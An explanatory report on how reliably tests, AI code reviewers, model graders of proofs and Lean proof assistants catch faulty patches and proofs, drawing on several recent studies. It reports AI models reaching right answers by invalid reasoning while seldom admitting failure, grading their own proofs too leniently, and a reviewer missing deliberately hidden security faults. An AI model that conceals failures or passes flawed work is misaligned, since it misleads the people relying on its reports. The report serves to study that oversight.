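Tests that check only a program's output can miss performance faults, because the result is the same however much time or memory the program uses. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists increased resource use among the problems that a functionally correct patch may introduce, along with duplicated logic and poor error handling. A time limit in the test suite would catch the worst slowdowns, but only if the test inputs were large enough to make a slow program exceed it.

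Reviewers in everyday projects may look less closely than METR's maintainers did. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written refactoring changes it studied. Some of the merged changes triggered new warnings from Bandit, a tool that flags possible security problems in Python code, but nobody had visibly discussed security before the merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which most AI-generated patches received no human review, so an automated check may be the only check such patches get.

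### People and a model critic

Software can also help people review code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on faults in code. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open files in a different directory called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out the error, which a test using only ordinary paths would have missed.

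For the main experiment, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded the bugs. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the code. They could run it and consult manuals, and they took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT reviewed the same code. Raters who did not know who had written each review judged whether it mentioned the inserted bug.

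Both models caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They acknowledge that some people could surely outperform the models, so the result applies to paid contractors and not to maintainers who know a project well.

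The choice of bugs could have favoured the models or the human reviewers. The contractors who inserted the bugs were asked to check that an existing model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder for models. But CriticGPT had trained on bugs made in the same way. On code with ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' reviews to the human ones 63% of the time. This is weaker evidence because preferences also depend on how well a review is written.

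The models sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and longer reviews tended to contain both more real bugs and more false ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a starting point, which they could delete, edit or add to. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. The contractors deleted comments more often than they added them, so they improved the reviews mostly by removing false alarms, and the teams did not get the full benefit of two independent searches for bugs. Contractors who reviewed the code before seeing the model's comments might have found more of the bugs it missed.

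This experiment used code with known bugs, so it shows little about how often a reviewer would reject a correct program. An AI reviewer that decides whether to accept a patch has to avoid rejecting correct patches as well as accepting faulty ones.

### AI reviewers that accept or reject patches

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both error rates for three recent Anthropic models. Each model reviewed the same 90 Django patches, which AI agents had written and which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The study labeled 55 patches wrong and 35 correct, based mostly on the stronger *SWE-ABS* tests. The reviewers could read the project, run commands and write their own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

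| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. False alarms were much less common, peaking at 20% for Haiku at medium effort. Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of passing patches for Django are wrong. At that rate, also requiring approval from Opus at high effort would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%, at a cost of about 12 cents per patch. That makes the review a useful second check, though about one accepted patch in 11 would still be wrong.

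Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, a company whose software has an AI reviewer check every change, so they had some interest in a favourable result. They published the plan for the Opus experiment before running it, but not the plans for Sonnet and Haiku.

The labels are a bigger problem, because strengthened tests can reject correct code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that *SWE-ABS* found and revised new tests tied to details of the official fix in 53 of 500 tasks. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels after the reviews and changed 11. In a further analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 itself judged the requirements and found that the request clearly called for the tested behaviour in only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. The request did not call for it in 32, and most of the other 17 were unclear.

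Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 disputed patches and rejected 15. If all 32 were correct, it would have accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches (35%) and rejected 17 of 67 correct ones (25%). It would then look better at catching wrong code but much worse at recognizing correct code. It accepted only one of the six patches that clearly broke a stated requirement, but six is too few to establish a rate.

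The false alarms are also open to dispute. Across the three models and three settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times. In 18 of those cases, the reviewer complained about a real defect that the official fix shares. These rejections count as errors because the official fix is the standard for the labels, although a maintainer might have wanted to know about the defects. Language models did this classification too, and no human checked it.

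Memorization may also have affected the verdicts. When Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the text of an issue, it could often reproduce the official fix, which suggests that the fix was in its training data. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of wrong patches on issues whose fix it had memorized completely, compared with 31% where it had memorized only part of the fix. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the memorized fix, but the issues with completely memorized fixes could also be harder to review.

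Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Trad and colleagues in which another model reviewer was only 55.4% accurate at detecting patches with deliberately hidden security faults. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises both its coding agents and their reviewers. Of its reviewers, only the one that had scored best against known answers separated failing patches from passing ones. A new model reviewer therefore needs testing against known errors before anyone relies on its verdicts.

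Adding a second model would catch more wrong patches, but fewer than the models' separate error rates suggest. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. They missed 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 if their misses had been independent, because patches that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the other. Shen and colleagues also cite work on R2E-Gym, a system for training coding agents, which found that checkers that run code and checkers that only read it have complementary strengths and work best together.

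No human reviewers judged the 90 patches, so the study can't show whether a maintainer would have done better or how much a person and a model would catch together. But in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model's comments described the fault that made the patch wrong. A person who read those comments could have decided that the fault mattered and rejected the patch. How much work this would take depends on how often the models raise similar concerns about correct patches they accept, which Shen and colleagues did not measure.

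## How well does software grade written mathematics?

Software grades written mathematics either by comparing the final answer with a stored key or by having a language model read the whole solution. Language models now almost always agree with people about whether an answer matches the key, but this doesn't help when the key is wrong or when bad reasoning leads to the right answer. Results for full proofs are mixed. In one large study, the best model agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other. In another, even the best model accepted 38% of the flawed proofs.

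### Matching answers to a key

Software that compares a student's answer with the key symbol by symbol will reject a correct answer written in a different form. In an example from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the key gives a set of numbers as (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and the student writes the equivalent "all real numbers except −4". In the rule-based system mentioned by Cai and colleagues, more than 38% of the responses marked wrong were right.

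One remedy is to ask only questions whose answers are easy to compare. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems from the research organization Epoch AI, uses only answers that are numbers or that SymPy can represent. This rules out many good questions, and a small formatting slip can still make the grader reject a correct answer.

Luong and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had a language model make the comparison instead. Their AnswerAutoGrader instructs Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the final answer in a solution and decide whether it means the same as the one in the answer key. They compared its verdicts with those of experts on 800 solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 wrote for competition problems.

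| Experts' verdict | Solutions | Grader accepted | Grader rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 275 | 1 (0.4%) | 274 |
| Right | 525 | 517 | 8 (1.5%) |

The grader and the experts disagreed on nine solutions (1.1%). Of the 282 answers the grader rejected, 8 (2.8%) were right, compared with 38% for the rule-based system, although the two systems graded different answers. The grader accepted one of the 275 wrong answers, so its true rate of false acceptance could be as high as about 2%. The study counts all nine disagreements as grader errors, but some may have been the experts' mistakes.

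A model grader is about as good as a person at the narrow task of matching answers to a key, and much faster. But if the key is wrong, people and software that rely on it will make the same mistake, and comparing their grades won't reveal it.

If the answer key to a problem is wrong, the software rejects every right answer and accepts any answer that repeats the key's mistake. If 10% of a benchmark's keys were wrong and the software compared answers perfectly, a model that solved every problem would score 90%, and all of its apparent failures would be errors in the benchmark. Marking the answers again against the same keys would give the same result, even with different software.

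Answer keys can be wrong even when experts write the problems for a benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The share with wrong keys may have been lower, because an error in a problem does not always make its key wrong. Outsiders had little chance to find the errors because most of the benchmark is private.

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

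Even with a perfect answer key, a right answer may not show that the solver could justify it. A problem from a 2024 selection test for the United States olympiad team asks for a proof that an angle is 45°. To turn it into a short-answer question, Luong and colleagues renamed the points and asked for a third of the angle, so the correct answer is 15. Someone who drew the figure carefully and measured the angle could answer 15 without proving anything.

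In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often models reach the right final answer through invalid reasoning. They collected model-written solutions with correct final answers to 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark built from recent competitions, and had people check whether the reasoning was valid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar scores for final answers. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Grading only the final answers would have hidden that o3 was much more likely to have guessed or left a gap.

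Answer matching accepts lucky guesses, which makes it unreliable only if the task is to show why the number is right. In that case, they are false acceptances that better comparison of answers cannot prevent.

A person or a program also has to read the argument itself, because incorrect solutions rarely disclose that the model failed. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and only 114 contained a statement that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3.

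### Human and model judges in the Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six language models for 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. Its 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why, without knowing which model had written it. They could consult the official solution when there was one, and could decline to judge a proof outside their expertise. They found 43% of the proofs correct.

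Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. Dekoninck and colleagues use this figure to estimate each judge's error rate, *p*. If the judges' errors are independent:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

This gives an error rate of about 5%. Most disagreements came from one judge overlooking an error, as in the teaching-assistant study, rather than from unclear instructions. The true rate will be higher if both judges tend to miss the same errors.

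After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a summary by o4-mini that pointed out possible problems without giving a verdict. They said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The judges' agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly, so there is little sign that the summaries biased them. Still, most of the labels are not fully independent of a language model's output.

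Dekoninck and colleagues then had models judge 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human label, for a single verdict and for the majority of five.

| Judge | Single verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

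GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels less often than a grader that rejected every proof, which would have agreed with 64% of them. GPT-5's majority verdict agreed with the human label about as often as two people agreed with each other. Under the same assumption of independent errors, GPT-5 would be wrong on about 4.6% of proofs and a human judge on about 5.1%.

That difference is far too small to show that GPT-5 is better. With 292 proofs, the 95% interval for its 90.8% runs from about 87.5% to 94%, and the human figure comes from a different sample of the corpus. Agreement with people also can't establish that a grader is more accurate than they are. The result does support the weaker claim that a good model can replace one human judge on competition proofs with little loss of accuracy.

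A model may grade its own proofs less accurately than those of other models. Dekoninck and colleagues compared how accurately four models graded their own proofs and each other's, and three of the four were least accurate on their own. For example, o3 gave the right verdict on 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with 83.1% of all proofs. The same weakness that leads a model to write a flawed argument may also lead it to accept that argument when grading.

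### What a high correlation can hide

Luong and colleagues also built ProofAutoGrader, which marks full proofs from 0 to 7. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. To test it, they had experts mark 840 proofs, written by 14 AI systems that each attempted the same 60 problems. The correlation between the experts' average mark for each system and the grader's was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. Across another 170 systems that Google had developed internally, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

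These figures suggest that the grader can rank AI systems fairly well. They are much weaker evidence of whether it marks any particular proof correctly, because errors on individual proofs largely average out in a system's overall score.

Suppose a grader accepts 40% of wrong proofs and rejects 10% of right ones. If a share *p* of a system's proofs is right, the grader accepts 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) of them, or 0.4 + 0.5*p*. The table applies this formula to four systems.

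| Proofs that are right | Proofs that pass | Passing proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 36% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% | 77% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |

Plotted against each other, the values in the first two columns fall on a straight line, so their correlation is exactly 1, and the grader ranks all four systems correctly. Yet almost two-thirds of the proofs it accepts from the weakest system are wrong. In practice, chance and any differences in the grader's error rates between systems would lower the correlation a little.

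A single unusual system can also produce a high correlation. On the advanced problems, the experts gave the best system 65.7% of the marks, the second-best 37.6%, and the other 12 less than 25% each. A grader that gave the best system a high mark and all the others the same low mark would have a correlation of about 0.81 with the experts. ProofAutoGrader's correlation was higher, at 0.93, but much of that may come from scoring the best system far above the rest.

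Luong and colleagues also tested models on single proofs, using 1,000 that experts had marked. The models had to call each proof correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the sample contained roughly equal numbers of each. The most accurate model, o3, chose the experts' category for 54.0% of the proofs, compared with about 25% expected from random guessing.

This test was harder than ProofAutoGrader's because the models had no reference solution or guidelines, and many of the proofs fell between fully correct and worthless. Some of the models' mistakes may also have been small, such as calling a correct proof almost correct. However, the test is closer to what a mathematician wants to know about a single proof.

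When ProofAutoGrader disagreed with the experts on the 840 proofs, it most often confused incorrect proofs with partly correct ones, which would not affect a pass-or-fail verdict. But it also sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked correct but unconventional solutions too harshly. Luong and colleagues recommend that people verify its individual marks, and used expert marks for their own main results on proofs.

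### University mathematics

Competition problems have short statements and well-known styles of solution, which may make their proofs easier to grade. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tested AI graders on more than 1,300 proofs written by five AI models. The proofs covered ten fields of mathematics, from late undergraduate to early graduate level.

Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs, each in their own field. Where possible, two experts independently marked the proofs for each problem, and a third settled any disagreement. A proof needed at least 0.9 out of 1 to pass, so it could have small faults in its explanation but not in its logic.

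Seven models then marked the same proofs. The table gives results for three of them. The figures marked "about" follow from the other results.

| Grader | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

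DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It wrongly accepted about 13% of all the proofs and wrongly rejected about 8%, so about 21% of its verdicts were wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly better, with about 18% wrong. About one in six of the proofs it accepted was flawed, and that share would be higher for proofs from weaker provers.

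Some of the flaws were straightforward. In one algorithms problem, models assumed that a graph was finite so that their induction would end, although the problem allowed any graph. In a problem about planar graphs, they assumed the correspondence they were supposed to verify and overlooked the requirement that the graph be connected. An argument like this can look complete to a reader who doesn't check its assumptions.

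Presentation seems to have influenced some graders. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were weak (0.17 and 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency, so a preference for polished writing does not explain why it accepted some incorrect proofs.

Some of the disagreement reflects different standards. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave lower marks than the experts, who accepted routine steps without a full derivation. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 higher than the experts'. The pass mark also affects what counts as an error, since a grader that gave 0.9 to a proof the experts had marked 0.75 would be counted as accepting a flawed proof. But Gonzalez and colleagues say that proofs marked 0.75 often contained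 subtle, fatal gaps, so accepting one was not always a trivial error.

Clearer instructions may not solve the problem. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalized advanced theorems used without proof, and its correlation with the experts barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. That comparison is not quite fair, because the experts had used the more permissive rubric, so there was no reason to expect closer agreement. The automated graders' marks are better evidence, because they hardly fell under the stricter rubric. Their average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, went from 0.957 to 0.926.

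The 38% false acceptance rate is much higher than GPT-5's could have been on the Open Proof Corpus. GPT-5's single verdicts disagreed with the human labels on 10.7% of those proofs, and 64% of the proofs were wrong, so its false acceptance rate would have been about 17% even if every disagreement was a false acceptance. The difference could come from the mathematics, the pass mark, the instructions or the models that wrote the proofs. A grader that has done well on competition proofs therefore needs separate testing before a university relies on it.

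Human experts also find this material hard to judge consistently. In *GTBench*, by Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), three experts marked models' answers to 11 graduate graph theory problems. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. On easier problems, agreement between one expert and GPT-4o, now an old model, ranged from 0.52 to 0.64. These ranges overlap, but the study is small and the two comparisons used different problems, so it can't show that GPT-4o was as consistent as an expert.

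Models have often marked students' work too harshly. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six model configurations mark 28 discrete mathematics exams, first strictly and then with instructions to credit valid ideas even if they were imperfectly presented. The generous instructions brought every model's marks closer to the human marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total, for example, fell from 12.7 points to 8.0.

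The same change lowered the correlation between Gemini's totals and the human totals from 0.58, the highest in the study, to 0.34. That drop could be chance, because with so few exams the 95% interval for the 0.58 runs from about 0.26 to 0.78. Even the highest correlation is too weak for a model to set students' grades alone. Sapkota and Murshed do not report how closely two human graders would have agreed, so readers can't tell whether a second person would have done much better.

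A model that grades another model's fluent proof too leniently may therefore grade a student's hurried proof too strictly. Models may be better suited to giving feedback than final marks. Gohr and colleagues found their system's feedback on early undergraduate homework comparable to that of human experts, though a small test on more advanced and unusual questions exposed significant gaps.

### Reference solutions and partial credit

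Giving partial credit is harder than deciding whether a proof is complete, because the grader has to judge how much progress an unfinished argument makes. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) tested whether known solutions help with this. They took MathArena solutions that human judges had marked from 0 to 7, randomly removed most of those marked 0, and used the remaining 385. They also marked 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to problems from the IMO Shortlist, from which each year's olympiad problems are chosen.

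They measured agreement with a weighted form of kappa, which treats large differences between marks as more serious than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between the two graders' marks for the same solution. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference expected if each grader's marks were assigned to solutions at random. Squaring makes a difference of three marks count nine times as much as a difference of one. The scale is the same as for ordinary kappa.

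When Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the solutions without help, it almost never gave less than 3, even to solutions that deserved 0. Its mark was within one point of the human mark for only 32% of the MathArena solutions. Giving every solution the most common human mark would have come within one point for 56%.

Mahdavi and colleagues then had the model work in five steps:

1. It sorted known solutions to the problem into groups that used similar ideas.
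2. It chose the group most like the solution it had to mark.
3. It broke the reference solution into its main steps.
4. It divided the seven marks among those steps to make a rubric.
5. It looked for errors, including contradictions with the reference solution, and marked the work against the rubric.

| What the grader had | Weighted kappa, MathArena | Weighted kappa, IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
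| Problem and solution only | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| A similar reference solution | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| A reference solution and a rubric, basic version | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| A reference solution and a rubric, best version | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement came from the rubric. Repeating the unaided marking and averaging the results gave no consistent benefit, so the gain did not come simply from more computing time.

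The reference solution mainly improved how the model awarded partial credit. Even without one, the model separated complete solutions from incomplete ones quite well, so these results don't show that a reference solution makes a grader better at finding errors. In the Open Proof Corpus, where the verdict was only correct or incorrect, official solutions didn't significantly change the accuracy of any model tested. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%.

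### Has any model grader beaten the experts?

A study that plants known errors could show that a model finds faults that experts miss. Ospanov and colleagues came close to this design with Trojan-Bench, released in October 2026. Its main part is 48 flawed solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. To make each one, they chose a target mark and altered a correct solution to lose the corresponding marks under a MathArena marking scheme. Two experts then marked the altered solutions.

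Weighted kappa between the experts was 0.76, and 85% of their marks were within one point of each other. Given both a reference solution and the marking scheme, none of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, a level education researchers have used as a minimum for automated scoring. Without them, the best result was 0.53.

Three of the four models that Ospanov and colleagues examined most closely graded too generously, even when each grade was the most common of 16 marks. Out of 7 points, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 2.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few.

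Ospanov and colleagues improved the results by having a model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each argument was, returning more often to the most promising marks. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57, compared with taking the most common of 16 marks under the same basic instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest with this method, at 0.66, which was still below the agreement between the experts.

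Trojan-Bench therefore does not support the claim that models grade better than experts. But its main comparison favours the experts, because the models had to match human marks, while the 0.76 measures only how well the experts agreed with each other. If both experts had missed the same planted error, a model that found it would have lost credit.

A second part of the study is a better test of the experts. Claude Opus 4.6 planted errors in solutions so that each would match a planned mark, and experts then marked 50 of them. Their weighted kappa with the planned marks was 0.78, and they gave exactly the planned mark to 67% of the solutions. So experts don't reliably recover the intended mark either, although the model may sometimes have planted an error that deserved a different penalty.

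The models graded solutions slightly better when a model had planted the errors than when people had. On the 48 solutions of each kind based on the 2025 olympiad, their weighted kappa was 0.07 higher on average for the model-planted errors. Results on such errors may therefore overstate how capable model graders are.

The strongest evidence in favour of model graders is still GPT-5's agreement with the judges in the Open Proof Corpus. Model graders are also cheaper. Running GPT-5 on all 292 proofs cost about $118, while the experts in *QEDBENCH* needed about 45 minutes per proof. Models have improved since these studies, so current graders may do better. The Open Proof Corpus tested models from 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro is no longer among the leading models.

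The best software grader in *QEDBENCH* accepted more than a third of the flawed proofs, even though experts had labelled the proofs and settled their disagreements. Such errors are especially serious for someone checking a new result, who needs to know whether that particular proof is right. A new theorem also has no reference solution or marking scheme, and without these, no model in *Trojan-Bench* came close to the experts' level of agreement.

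## What can a proof assistant settle that referees cannot?

A new theorem has no reference solution or marking scheme, but a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof without them. It can do this even when the proof is too long or too specialized for any referee, though people still have to judge the formal statement.

### How a kernel checks a proof

Two lines of Lean are enough to state and prove that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true:

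```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. In programming, every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of numbers". Lean also treats a statement as a type, and a proof of it as a value, or term, of that type. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence, and *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* (The Indian Express) describes it as the basis of proof assistants.

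The symbol ∧ means "and", and a proof of *p* ∧ *q* is a pair that contains a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*. The type *A* → *B* contains the functions that turn a proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. Proving the theorem *p* ∧ *q* → *q* ∧ *p* therefore means writing a function that turns any proof of *p* ∧ *q* into a proof of *q* ∧ *p*.

The second line is that function. It takes a pair, *h*, and returns the two halves in the opposite order. The kernel checks it by working out the type of each part.

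| Part of the proof | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| h | *p* ∧ *q* | The function starts from a proof of *p* ∧ *q* |
| h.right | *q* | It is the right half of the pair |
| h.left | *p* | It is the left half of the pair |
| ⟨h.right, h.left⟩ | *q* ∧ *p* | It pairs a proof of *q* with a proof of *p* |
| The whole function | *p* ∧ *q* → *q* ∧ *p* | It turns *h* into that pair |

The type of the whole function matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had left the halves in their original order, the pair would have had the type *p* ∧ *q* and the kernel would have rejected it. A human reader might have let the mistake pass because the author's meaning was obvious.

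Longer proofs work the same way. A proof that something holds for every number is a function that takes any number *n* and returns a proof that it holds for *n*, so the kernel can check a claim about infinitely many numbers without trying any of them. When a proof uses an earlier theorem, the kernel checks that the theorem's conditions hold at that point. It checks familiar-looking steps as closely as any others, unlike the readers who missed the error in Voevodsky's lemma.

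Few people write terms by hand. They usually write short commands called tactics, which run programs that try to construct the term, or they ask a language model to write the code. The kernel recomputes every type, however the term was produced. A faulty tactic or model may fail to find a proof, but it can't get an invalid one accepted unless the kernel is faulty too. This is most useful when nearly all attempts are wrong, because even a low false acceptance rate could then let through more invalid proofs than valid ones.

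The main drawback of proof assistants has been the time needed to translate a proof into formal language, whereas a referee can start reading it immediately. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn says that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes several days or weeks, even when the software already has all the necessary concepts.

### Proofs that few people could judge

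Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Referees for *Annals of Mathematics* reviewed it for years but could not certify it as a whole, according to The Indian Express, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. In 2014, he and his collaborators completed a formal proof of the entire theorem.

The referees' problem was the amount of material. Several people can divide up a proof of that size, but each has to trust the others' work, and nobody can stay fully attentive through a long calculation. A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to every step, however long the proof is.

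In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked people who formalize mathematics to check one of his proofs, because nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm it was right. Spektrum reports that they confirmed the proof after half a year.

Kevin Buzzard gives a fuller timetable in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of the Lean community's discussions. Scholze's theorem concerned Ext groups, a tool from algebra that Lean's library did not yet contain. Scholze reduced the theorem to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects in under ten lines. Volunteers formalized the roughly eight-page proof of that statement in six months, but they needed more than another year to formalize the reduction.

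An expert would have read those ten lines quickly because the ideas behind them were standard. Formalizing those lines took longer than formalizing the difficult part because someone first had to build the definitions. The time a formal check takes can therefore depend more on what the library already contains than on how hard a specialist finds the argument.

Hales and Scholze both turned out to be right. Their cases show that a kernel can establish that a proof is correct when referees can't, but they don't show how often referees are wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov's false theorem is a better example of an error that a formal check might have prevented. Simpson's counterexample didn't identify the faulty step in the proof, but anyone trying to formalize the proof would have got stuck at a particular step.

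### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that the model wrote about 13 million lines of Lean and proved tens of thousands of intermediate results in 11 days. A first attempt, with many copies of the model working together, stalled when the copies lost track of the project's state. The successful attempt used a shared record of which theorems depended on which others.

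The formal proof used the mathematics of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had accepted that proof for three decades, so formalizing it mainly confirmed a result few doubted. It also showed that translating a proof into a formal language no longer had to take years.

Buzzard could not confirm the result at first. In his Xena post of 12 November, he says he downloaded the code but ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

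The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, says this factor is probably very large in its own field, which may explain why researchers there have formalized so little. Wiles's paper has 129 pages, so Claude's version contains about 100,000 lines for each page. That ratio overstates the difficulty of the translation, because the formal proof has to include earlier results that the paper only cites. Models can also write code that is far longer than necessary, as the much shorter versions of the Riemann proof show.

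### The four criteria for the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without a written argument for a referee to read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his account of them "might make zero sense", but said that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

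Mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced their verdict the next day. They based it on four criteria from Buzzard's post:

1. The formal statement is the Riemann Hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
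4. The proof is valid.

Checking whether the formal statement is right depended mainly on human judgment. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis amounts to saying that, for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Each exclusion needs a reason. The hypothesis leaves out the negative even numbers because mathematicians already knew they were zeros. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the definition excludes 1 regardless of the value Mathlib assigns there. A reader also has to confirm that Mathlib's ζ is Riemann's function.

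*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about prime numbers, and that proof would have been unlikely to work if the basic definitions were wrong. Because the statement existed before the proof, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to be easier to prove.

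Compiling the code took computing power but little judgment. But Lean code can compile with gaps, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Sutherland therefore listed every assumption behind the library's five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out both gaps and added assumptions.

Community members wrote the statement in a file that imported only Mathlib, and two tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem. In another discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute had urged the community to test one of these tools, Comparator, thoroughly before anyone needed it. Sutherland also confirmed that the compiled Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed the definition of ζ.

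This comparison greatly reduces how much a person has to read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the library's 175,187 files contain all the claims being proved. A reader can be certain what the theorem is even if the other 175,185 files are unreadable.

Several checkers then tested whether the proof was valid. They ran on an exported copy of the proof, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), which reprints the communities' statement in full. The copy is plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. One checker, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own correctness. In Sutherland's test, it accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

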